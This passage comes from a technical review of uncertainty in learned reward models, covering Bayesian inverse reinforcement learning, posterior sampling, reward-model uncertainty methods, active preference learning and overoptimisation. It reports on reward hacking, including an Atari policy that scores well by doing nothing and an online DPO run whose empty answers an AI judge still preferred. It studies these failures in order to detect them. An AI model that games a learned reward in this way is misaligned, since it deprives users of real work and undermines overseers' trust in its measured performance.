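Suppose Rob can reach the target in four steps by crossing one square of lava, or in six by going around it, and loses a point for each step. The short route scores −4 if lava is harmless and −14 if it is harmful, and its expected score is −5. The detour scores −6 either way. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore crosses the lava, even though its posterior includes the possibility that lava is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have Rob draw a set of reward functions from the posterior and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. With this more cautious planning rule, Rob takes the detour.

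In a harder version of the experiment, Rob had no lava detector and saw each square as a list of 50 measurements. Alice's reward came from examples of dirt, grass and target squares. The cautious robot still avoided lava far more often than the literal one. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

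The same caution would keep Rob away from "a giant pot of gold", as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, because Rob is as uncertain about an unfamiliar good thing as about an unfamiliar bad one. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Planning for the worst case requires a reference point too. Adding a constant to every reward never changes which route has the highest average, but adding a different constant under each hypothesis can change which hypothesis counts as the worst. If the designer sets the value of one action to zero under every hypothesis, Rob will choose a different action only if it is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards against Rob's typical behaviour in training.

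A designer can also supply more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then treats these rewards as observations of one intended reward.

### When does uncertainty change what an agent does?

Rob's willingness to cross the lava is an example of a general result. Ramachandran and Amir proved that if an agent wants to maximise expected reward and will learn nothing more, its best policy is the one that would be best if the posterior mean were the true reward function. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects, where the weights depend on how often and how soon it reaches each situation. Because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, replacing each uncertain reward with its mean leaves the expected value of every policy unchanged.

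Suppose an assistant can give a safe answer worth 2 to the user, or a bold answer that is equally likely to be worth 5 or 0. The bold answer has a mean of 2.5, so the assistant gives it. If the bold answer is instead equally likely to be worth 105 or −100, the mean is still 2.5 and the assistant still gives it.

Keeping the whole posterior can improve a decision because an answer's mean value may differ from its most probable value. If an answer is worth 3 with a probability of 90 per cent and −30 otherwise, its most probable value is 3 but its mean is −0.3. A system that kept only the most probable hypothesis would prefer this answer to a safe one worth 0. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) applies averaging over a posterior to the steps of a language model's reasoning, with an ensemble of reward models as the hypotheses.

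The spread of the distribution matters as well as its mean only if the agent can ask, can wait, or is averse to risk.

We can calculate the value of asking. If the assistant first finds out what the bold answer is worth, it can give the bold answer when it is worth 5 and the safe one otherwise. This averages 3.5, which is 1 more than the assistant can expect without asking, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the value by less than 1. With the wider gamble, the average after asking is 53.5, and asking is worth up to 51. The bold answer has the same mean value in both gambles, so asking is worth more in the second only because the possible values are further apart.

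The same reasoning applies to waiting when the agent will get the information without asking. The agent should wait if the benefit of the information outweighs the harm from the delay and the options will still be open. The off-switch game, a model of an AI that a person may shut down, builds on this reasoning.

A risk-averse agent gives up some average reward to avoid bad outcomes. If the assistant judges each answer by its worst case, it gives the safe answer in both gambles and loses half a point on average. Bajgar and colleagues measured this trade-off in their grid worlds by training policies to do well in the worst tenth of the posterior. With slow, nearly exact sampling, the average in that tenth rose by about 4 per cent, which is within the margin of error, and the average over the whole posterior fell by about 4 per cent. With their own faster method, the average in the worst tenth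 rose by about 1 per cent and the overall average fell by 16 per cent. They suggest that the faster method estimates the extremes of the posterior, which a cautious agent relies on, less accurately than its centre.

### Fast inference from comparisons

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) tested both the posterior mean and the lower tail on Atari games. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would again have had to solve a whole task for each candidate reward function, so drawing a single sample from the posterior would have taken more than ten hours on these games.

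"Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences" replaces the Boltzmann rule for actions with the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons between recorded games. A program can then find the likelihood of a comparison by adding up the candidate rewards over each recording, without working out how to play. A neural network, trained and then frozen, summarises each moment of play as 64 numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The program adds up the 64 numbers over each recording only once, so testing a new set of weights on 12 recordings takes only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. From comparisons of all 66 pairs of recordings, a laptop drew 100,000 samples of the weights in about five minutes.

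The drawback of this speed is that the posterior covers only the 64 weights. If the frozen network does not encode something that matters, no choice of weights can represent it, and the spread of the posterior will not show that it is missing. The comparisons were also error-free, because they came from the true game scores.

Policies trained on the posterior mean scored higher than the best recording in all five games. They also beat policies trained on the most probable reward function in three of the games, and did slightly worse in the other two. The largest difference was in the driving game Enduro, where policies trained on the mean scored 488 on average and those trained on the most probable function scored 135.

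Brown and colleagues then used the posterior to look for *reward hacking*, in which a policy gets a high learned score without doing what people wanted. For each policy, they calculated the average score over the posterior and the 5th percentile, which is the score the policy has a 95 per cent probability of exceeding.

| Game and policy | Posterior mean | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
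| Beam Rider, best of four partly trained policies | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the shooting game Beam Rider, a policy that never uses the controls survives until the emulator times out, collecting a little learned reward almost constantly. Its mean learned reward is the highest of the five policies tested, so an agent choosing by the mean alone would pick it. The problem is visible in the 5th percentile. A later overview, *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025), calls this work the first practical approach to detecting reward hacking automatically.

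In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, the 5th percentile was far lower for a policy that played very well than for one that never released the ball. The good policy scored 401 and the best recording only 32, so the policy was breaking bricks that no recording had reached, and the comparisons could not rule out that hitting them was bad. As in the pot of gold example, a low 5th percentile shows that a policy is unfamiliar but not that it is bad.

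Brown and colleagues corrected the error by adding one game played by each of the two Breakout policies, ranking the good policy's game above all the original recordings and the idle policy's game below them. When they reran the inference, the good policy's 5th percentile rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and the idle policy's fell from 1.0 to −13.5.

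## How is that uncertainty computed for language models, and how accurate is it?

Brown and colleagues' sampling was fast because only 64 weights were uncertain. A reward model built from a language model may have 8 billion. Each step of a random walk through their possible values would require running the whole network again on every comparison, and exploring so many dimensions would take far too many steps. The Laplace approximation needs a table relating the uncertainty about each weight to the uncertainty about every other one, which for 8 billion weights would have 64 billion billion entries.

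Researchers therefore approximate the posterior, usually by treating only a small part of the network as uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four common methods. Each method assigns every answer a reward r and an uncertainty u. Developers can use u to choose which comparisons to collect next or to penalise answers whose reward is uncertain.

### Ensembles and dropout

In an ensemble, r is the average of several models' scores and u is their standard deviation. The models start from different random values. Training makes their scores agree where the comparisons determine the answer, but the scores may still differ elsewhere. Training an ensemble resembles sampling from a posterior, but nothing ensures that models appear in proportion to their posterior probability.

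Christiano and colleagues trained three separate reward models, which takes a lot of computation when each is a large language model. An ensemble needs less if its members share one frozen language model that turns each question and answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers summarising the text. Several small networks, called heads, turn the embedding into scores. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, with a training penalty that keeps each one near its own random starting point so that they stay different. A second penalty keeps the rewards centred on zero. Without it, two heads could agree about every comparison but score the same answer 3 and 103, giving a standard deviation of about 71, because comparisons depend only on the differences between scores.

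No head can use a detail that the shared embedding leaves out. Ensembles of *low-rank adapters* (LoRA) avoid this by also changing the layers that produce the embedding. For a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter adds the product of two smaller matrices, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The ensemble in *RewardUQ* has eight adapters.

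*Dropout* needs only one trained model. It switches off a random selection of a network's units, normally just during training. If developers leave it on when scoring, each random selection gives a slightly different score, and the spread of these scores serves as u. The version in *RewardUQ* takes its reward from the probabilities of a policy trained with DPO. It switches off between 1 and 10 per cent of the final embedding and repeats the calculation 20 times. The size of the spread depends on the percentage the developers choose.

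### The Laplace approximation on a linear head

The fourth method freezes the language model and gives it the simplest possible head, which multiplies each number in the embedding z by a weight and adds up the results. With θ as the list of weights, the reward and its uncertainty are:

r = θ·z

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

The prior for each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero, and the Laplace approximation gives a normal posterior centred on the most probable θ. The table H records how much evidence there is about θ in each direction it could vary. Every comparison adds evidence in the direction of the difference between the two answers' embeddings, because only that difference affects the predicted choice. The prior adds the same small amount in every direction. Inverting H gives the uncertainty about θ, which is lower in directions with more evidence.

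Suppose the embedding has two numbers, one for accuracy and one for humour, and the designers have 99 comparisons in which the answers differ by one unit of accuracy and are equally funny. If the prior adds 1 to each, H contains 100 for accuracy and 1 for humour. An answer with one unit of accuracy and no humour has a u of √(1/100), or 0.1, while an answer with one unit of humour and no accuracy has a u of 1, because none of the comparisons tested humour.

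Suppose two answers contain the same joke, but only one answer is accurate. Each has a u of about 1, but the uncertainty about the difference between them is only 0.1, because the doubt about humour affects both equally. Separate intervals for the two answers can therefore overlap even when the data clearly show which one people prefer.

The full formula for H gives less weight to comparisons whose result the model could already predict, and no comparison gets a weight above a quarter. Like earlier work, *RewardUQ* leaves out these weights, so H takes less computation to update. Omitting them at least halves u wherever the data outweigh the prior. The study uses intervals of r ± 0.5u for the linear head and r ± 2u for the head ensemble and dropout. The widths therefore depend partly on the study's settings, and we can't read them as the 90 per cent intervals of an exact posterior.

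### Lack of data or randomness?

Some reward models predict a variance as well as a mean for each answer, but this variance usually gives different information from the four methods above. As *RewardUQ* explains, the variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, whereas those methods try to estimate epistemic uncertainty. If 10,000 comparisons show that people split evenly over puns, the model can fit this by giving puns a large variance, although the designers already know a great deal about how people react to puns. The same model may predict a small variance for a kind of answer it has never seen.

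In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) predict several quantiles of the rating an answer might receive. They then use held-out ratings to set the width of the intervals so that about 90 per cent of ratings fall inside. Such an interval can be wide because raters disagree, because the model has learned too little to predict the rating well, or both.

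They also tested whether predictions with low stated uncertainty are more accurate. For each method, they measured the average squared error of the predicted ratings on the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
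| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Quantile intervals | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Every method did better than a randomly chosen half, and dropout and the ensemble each outperformed the other on at least one dataset. The methods also make different predictions, so the table combines the effects of better scores and better estimates of which scores to trust.

### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* tested the four methods starting from two families of model. The first was Qwen3, a family of general language models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The second was Skywork-Reward-V2, from 0.6 to 8 billion, whose developers had already trained Qwen3 models as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter ensemble and dropout needed more computation, so the researchers tried them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on three sets of comparisons: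 UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork's (77,000) and one made for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). They tested every model on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

To rank the methods, they called a prediction confident if the two answers' intervals did not overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of each that were confident. The ranking score is:

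CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right. It is confident about 400 of those and about 40 of its 200 mistakes, so its score is 400/840 − 40/360, or 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that is confident about everything scores 800/840 − 200/360, or 0.40. The score can therefore favour a model that never expresses doubt over one that is usually right about when to doubt. The researchers partly guarded against this by excluding badly calibrated settings before using the score to choose among the rest.

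The linear head with the Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the embedding frozen did much better when they started from Skywork models than from general ones. With general models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can improve the embedding during training. Most earlier studies started from general models, so *RewardUQ* suggests that many would have got better results with a different starting model.

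This makes sense if the embedding contains most of a reward model's information about preferences. It also shows that the linear head's uncertainty is incomplete. H accounts for the comparisons used to train the head, but uncertainty about θ doesn't include uncertainty about what the embedding learned from the 26 million earlier ones.

Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They measured calibration by sorting predictions into groups, comparing each group's average predicted probability with how often the predicted answer was the preferred one, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, this calibration error was below 10 percentage points with every method. The error of the upper and lower bounds rose sharply for one of the largest models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with an ensemble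 of heads.

*RewardUQ* did not train any policy against these reward models, so that it could measure the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning.

### Two newer Bayesian designs

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the form of the reward. Its model describes each answer by the strengths of about a thousand factors. Each factor has a value that is the same for all answers, and the reward is the sum of strength times value. None of these numbers can be negative, and the priors favour numbers near zero, so only a few factors should matter for any answer. The model treats both strengths and values as uncertain and learns a distribution for each by *variational inference*, which chooses, from a family of convenient distributions, one that explains the data well without moving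 too far from the prior.

With 40,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter starting model, the design reached 72.5 per cent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 64.5 per cent for a standard reward model and 65.2 per cent for an ordinary ensemble. The gain was much smaller when the starting model was already strong: an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model improved from 93.1 to 93.6 per cent. The design also reduced the common bias towards longer answers. On pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

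Duan and colleagues then trained a policy on the new rewards. In a blind test of 50 pairs, two experts preferred its answers 51 per cent of the time and the starting model's 31 per cent; the rest were ties. The test shows that the reward was useful, but not how much the Bayesian part contributed, because the starting model had not been trained on these rewards.

These results measure accuracy and bias, not whether the model is uncertain where it is wrong, and there is reason to doubt that it is. The strict variational formula gives a weight of 1 to the term that pulls each answer's factors toward the prior, but Duan and colleagues got their best results with a weight of 0.00001. At that weight, the prior serves more to simplify the model than to produce an accurate posterior.

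Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model that adapts to new preferences without further training. It takes some example comparisons, then gives each of two new answers a utility and a confidence. These define a *Beta distribution* over the probability that a person prefers the first answer. The gap in utility sets the mean, through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the confidences set the concentration, τ. With a mean of 80 per cent, the standard deviation is 16 percentage points when τ is 5 and 6 points when τ is 50. During training, a penalty pulls the distribution towards a uniform one, in which all probabilities are equally likely. The pull weakens with more examples.

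On RM-Bench, a test of subtle errors and misleading style, the new model's accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent with one example to 70.8 per cent with 64. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model got 70.2 per cent, so the new model's main advantage is flexibility. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, it followed them up to 89 per cent of the time, whereas a fixed reward model cannot adapt to examples. A small model trained in mathematics with the new model as its reward scored 53.8 per cent on a standard test, compared with 50.4 per cent when the reward came from a program that checked the final answers.

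Hong and colleagues also report that an unusual measure of calibration error falls from 0.099 with eight examples to 0.076 with 64. They reversed a share of the examples, say 30 per cent, and checked whether the model reversed its choice on the same share of new pairs. A well-calibrated model need not do this, because it could give the usual favourite a 70 per cent chance in every pair and so rank it first every time. The measure also does not depend on τ, because it uses only which answer has the higher utility.

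The paper's theorem gives a reason to be careful with τ. For a single training pair, the τ that minimises the loss is 2 plus the number of examples divided by a constant the developers choose. With that constant at 0.1, the best τ is 12 after one example and 82 after eight. Repeating the calculation for a pair people disagree on changes the mean but not τ. So the better training works, the more closely the stated confidence tracks the number of examples, regardless of their relevance.

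### From a benchmark to a policy's own answers

A model's predictions can be well calibrated and still give little information. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that a model has no calibration error if it always predicts the overall average, which for comparisons means giving each response in a pair a 50 per cent chance of being preferred.

A low average calibration error can also hide large errors among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones a policy will favour. Suppose a model predicts that 95 per cent of the answers in its top-scoring group are good, but only 55 per cent are. If that group contains 1 per cent of all answers, it adds only 0.004 to the average error. But a system that draws 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63 per cent chance of choosing from that group.

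Training the policy creates a further problem, because the policy then produces answers unlike those in the benchmark. The 90 per cent guarantee from Pan and colleagues assumes that the calibration data and the new answers are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift in the answers during policy training may make the intervals less reliable.

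*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited comparisons between the starting model's answers may fail to lead to the best policy. If no setting of the reward model matches people's preferences everywhere, training picks the one that best fits the answers compared, and the policy then shifts toward different answers. More comparisons of the same kind still shrink u, so the reward model can become more certain without becoming more accurate on the answers the policy now gives.

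Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during training on mathematics problems, where an answer key shows which answers are right. Their judge, built by their own company, estimates the probability that a solution is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers from other models, froze it, and used it to train a small language model for 100 steps. Over the 25,600 answers produced during training, the calibration error was 0.074, and the judge's estimates were slightly too cautious throughout. When they trained only on problems the model usually failed, the judge gave an average probability of 28 per cent to answers that were right 17 per cent of the time, though it still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well. The share of wrong answers it accepted did not grow during training, so the overestimate probably came from the harder problems rather than from the model learning to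 exploit the judge.

Human preferences have no answer key, so to repeat this check for a reward model learned from comparisons, developers would have to keep asking people to judge the policy's latest answers.

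## Does uncertainty help decide which comparisons to collect?

Asking people to judge a policy's latest answers is slow. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, assume that comparing two summaries takes five minutes, so 100,000 comparisons would take one person about four years of full-time work. *Active learning* tries to reduce the number of comparisons needed by choosing those that would improve the reward model most.

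If a reward model already gives one answer a 99 per cent chance of winning, collecting a comparison for that pair will probably change the model little. Pairs with a predicted chance of 50 per cent look more promising, but that prediction can be an average of models that agree or models that disagree. Suppose three equally credible reward models estimate the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B. For one pair of answers they give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and for another they give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the average is 0.5 for both pairs. If the person picks A from the first pair, each model's probability stays at one third under Bayes' rule, because all three gave that choice the same chance. If the person picks A from the second pair, the models' probabilities become 7, 33 and 60 per cent.

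We can measure this difference with *entropy*, the uncertainty of an event with probability p, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the outcome is certain. The information we can expect from a comparison is then:

expected information = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

The first term is the total uncertainty about what the person will pick. The second is the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if we knew which model was right. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic uncertainty, which is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − (0.47 + 1 + 0.47)/3, or about 0.35 bits, for the second. The subtraction also lowers the value of questions that a person could answer only by guessing.

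A simpler rule is to choose the pair for which the models' probabilities have the highest variance. This is often the same pair that the information formula selects, but not always. Suppose two models give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 for one pair, and 0.01 and 0.35 for another. The variance rule selects the first pair, because its probabilities are further apart. The information formula selects the second, by 0.17 bits to 0.12, because a pick that one model gave a 1 per cent chance would almost rule that model out.

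### From driving simulators to summaries

Active preference learning developed in robotics, where the reward functions were small enough to reason about directly. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare two trajectories, such as two ways for a car to behave in traffic. Their program constructed each pair, within the limits of how the car can move, so that the answer would rule out as much of the space of candidate reward functions as possible. In a simulated driving task, it reached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct them.

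In the same year, Christiano and colleagues used the variance rule with their three reward models. According to Gleave and Irving, the rule made learning more efficient in about three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks.

Gleave and Irving then tried active learning on a language model with 417 million parameters, using the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human choice for the one that looked most informative, until it had used 4,096. They tried the variance rule, one that chose pairs closest to 50–50, and one that followed the highest reward predicted by a randomly chosen member of the ensemble. None did significantly better than choosing at random.

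To find out why, they trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth, so they knew exactly how random each simulated choice was. They then trained an ensemble on some of the simulated choices and checked whether its members disagreed most where their predictions were most wrong. The correlation was at most 0.36. They suspected the members were too alike, because all started from the same pretrained language model and differed at first only in their final layer. Another possible reason is that the program could only choose among existing pairs of summaries, and newly written pairs might have been more informative.

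### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a much better result. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy, its method used fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

Their reward model is an *epistemic neural network*, which takes an extra input that selects one of 100 ensemble members, each giving a different reward. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks that take the language model's embedding as input. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained. Training makes the second network cancel out the first only where there are enough comparisons, so elsewhere the random networks keep the members' rewards different. This is one way to maintain the variety that Gleave and Irving's ensemble seemed to lack, and it adds well under 5 per cent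 to the number of parameters.

For each question, the policy writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 members gives a probability for each pair, and the program collects a comparison for the pair whose probabilities vary most. In one example, the policy had to say whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The probabilities varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

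The tenfold figure reflects a switch from offline to online training as well as this selection. The offline baseline, ordinary RLHF, collected every comparison of the starting model's answers before any training began. The new online method updated both models after every 64 choices and collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Online training often works for a while and then collapses, which the researchers prevented by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

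Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that asked for a comparison between two randomly chosen answers out of the 16, which is the right control for measuring the effect of selection. Both online versions did much better than offline RLHF, and the one with active selection did best. They conclude that online training and selection each bring "enormous gains", but they plot the learning curves without giving a figure for how much each contributed.

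Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF, a 1,000-fold gain. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate and extended it. Offline RLHF had at most 200,000 choices in the experiments, so the projection extends its curve 5,000-fold. If we assume the tenfold gain starts at 20,000 choices, the projection implies that 50 times as many choices with their method would match 5,000 times as many with offline RLHF. The equivalent number of offline choices would then grow as roughly the 2.2th power of the number of online choices. If the power were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

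A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated all of these choices by drawing from Bradley-Terry probabilities. The learner's choice model was therefore exactly right, which it would not be for human raters. The same simulator also calculated the win rates.

### No consistent gain in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from selecting comparisons in online DPO, where a policy trains directly on comparisons of its own latest answers. The experiments used four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and AI judges chose between the answers. The selection rule keeps the questions for which the policy's answers are least predictable, then picks the answer pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, the reward implied by how much more likely training has made each answer.

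In the tests on harmlessness, a judge compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, and the win rate was how often it preferred the trained policy's. With a strong open reward model as the judge, random and active selection gave win rates within about one percentage point of each other for two policies, and random selection was ahead by four points for the third. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection was ahead for all three, by 3 to 19 points. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

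Active selection seemed to prevent some collapses. In one run with the small model Gemma-2B, every sampled answer was empty after 500 training steps, yet the judge still preferred the empty answers more than 70 per cent of the time. With that judge, Gemma-2B's average accuracy on seven standard tests fell by 9.6 points under random selection and rose by 0.1 under active selection. With a weaker judge, it fell by 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 under active selection, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell by 11.5 and 0.9 points respectively. But each setting had only three runs, and a single collapse could account for most of an average fall of this size.

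The extra time matters a lot when an AI judge can make each comparison in a moment. With human raters, the delay would be worthwhile if selection saved even one comparison per cycle, because 172 extra seconds of computing is less than the five minutes that Gleave and Irving assume for one human comparison.

### Small reward models and sixty questions

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared several ways of representing uncertainty, using the same rule to select questions each time. The experiments used small neural networks on 12 simulated control tasks. Each task started with eight comparisons and allowed only 60 questions after that.

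The PreferenceEKF method trains a network briefly on the initial comparisons and records how its weights change. It then lets the weights vary only along 200 directions found from those changes. A *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity as measurements arrive, keeps a normal distribution over the position along those directions. After each new choice, the filter approximates the Bradley-Terry formula with a straight line near the current estimate, which makes updating the distribution a simple calculation. The program can then draw 100 reward models from the distribution and calculate the expected information from each possible question. Training took about 12 minutes, compared with almost six hours for the Laplace approximation.

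The table shows how much active selection improved learning over random selection with each method, measured by the normalised area under the learning curve. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least this large if active selection made no difference.

| Method | Gain from active selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
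| Random walk over the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active PreferenceEKF beat the active ensemble by 0.05. Choosing the questions accounted for only 0.01 of PreferenceEKF's score, so it would still have beaten the active ensemble with random questions. On these tasks, a better way of learning from each answer helped more than a better choice of questions.

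These gains also depended on the selection rule. When Zhou and Biyik replaced expected information with the variance rule, or with a rule that chose the pair whose outcome was most uncertain overall, active selection did no better than random selection for either PreferenceEKF or the random walk.

### Why do the results conflict?

The results conflict partly because the studies used different baselines. Oh and colleagues compared active selection with random selection, both with online training. Asghari and colleagues got their tenfold figure by comparing active selection with online training to random selection with offline training, so the figure would probably have been well above one even if active selection hadn't helped.

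The reward model may explain more, because with a separate reward model the policy can train on different pairs from the ones raters judge. Asghari and colleagues ask raters about disputed pairs, but they train the policy on the answers with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, including answers to questions for which they collect no feedback. DPO uses the same pair for both purposes. A disputed pair may reveal a lot about what people want and still be a poor training example if its two answers are about equally good. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, and the results were not competitive.

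*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. The researchers used several rules to choose pairs of answers from 30 language models, had an AI judge pick the better answer in each pair, and trained both a DPO policy and a reward model on each resulting dataset. The table gives the improvement over the starting model. They treat differences below 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

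| How the pair is chosen | DPO policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that may each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a small and a large model from one family | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs made DPO worse than random selection did, but produced a reward model about as good as random selection's. DPO did best with a fixed pairing that used no uncertainty estimates and always counted the larger model's answer as the winner, so it seems to benefit mainly from a clear difference in quality. The same pairing produced a poor reward model, probably because its answers were too alike from one question to the next. Choosing pairs with the largest *plausible* gap in quality, which counts uncertainty in a pair's favour, worked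 well for both DPO and the reward model.

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested also selects for large gaps, but it did not help. Both answers in their experiment came from the same policy, so they may rarely have differed much in quality. The policy also estimated the gaps itself, and its estimates may be least reliable where it most needs correcting.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for nearly the opposite rule, which is to ask about pairs that are close to a tie. Suppose the plausible reward gap for one pair runs from 1 to 5, and for another from −0.5 to 0.5. The first range is wider, but it is entirely above zero, so it is already clear which answer people prefer. Zhao and Jun would ask about the second pair. They report better results than existing methods. They aim to predict the winner of every pair in a fixed collection, so they have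 to settle the close cases, but a policy may gain little from learning which of two almost equal answers is slightly better.

Uncertainty can guide which answers a policy produces as well as which ones people compare. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a bonus to online DPO for answers in directions that past comparisons have covered poorly, and report consistent improvements over other methods. The bonus is calculated in essentially the same way as a linear head's uncertainty, so DPO can benefit from uncertainty estimates even where filtering its pairs does not help.

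The source of the feedback may matter as much as the algorithm. Gleave and Irving found no gain from active selection when they used choices that people had made. Zhou and Biyik replaced simulated choices with crowd-sourced human ones and found that no method did better with active selection than with random selection, which they suspect is because the raters had different preferences. An unexpected choice from a simulated judge is good evidence about the single standard it applies, but in a crowd it may only mean that a different person answered. Asghari and colleagues have two online versions, one that asks about random pairs and one that asks about disputed pairs. Comparing these with human raters would be a good test of whether selection saves human effort, but so far they have compared them only with the simulator.

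## What goes wrong when a learned score is optimised hard?

Even with carefully chosen comparisons, the reward model will score some answers too high and others too low. These errors may cancel out across all answers, but not among the highest-scoring ones, because an answer can score highly either by being good or by being overrated. The top-scoring answer is usually there for both reasons.

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the answer's expected quality is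 only about 1.8. Picking the answer with the highest true quality would give an average of about 2.5.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that, for normal distributions, quality's expected share of the winning score equals its share of the score's variance. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, quality accounts for one fifth of the variance. This less accurate reward model raises the winner's expected score to 5.6 but lowers its expected quality to 1.1.

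In this example, selecting from more answers always raises the expected quality. The highest-scoring of 10,000 answers has an expected score of 5.4 and an expected quality of 2.7, about half the score.

### Errors with heavy tails

That conclusion depends on very large errors being extremely rare. When quality and error are both normally distributed, an answer that scores 10 probably has a quality near 5 and an error near 5. The chance that both exceed 5 is about ten billion times the chance that the error alone exceeds 10.

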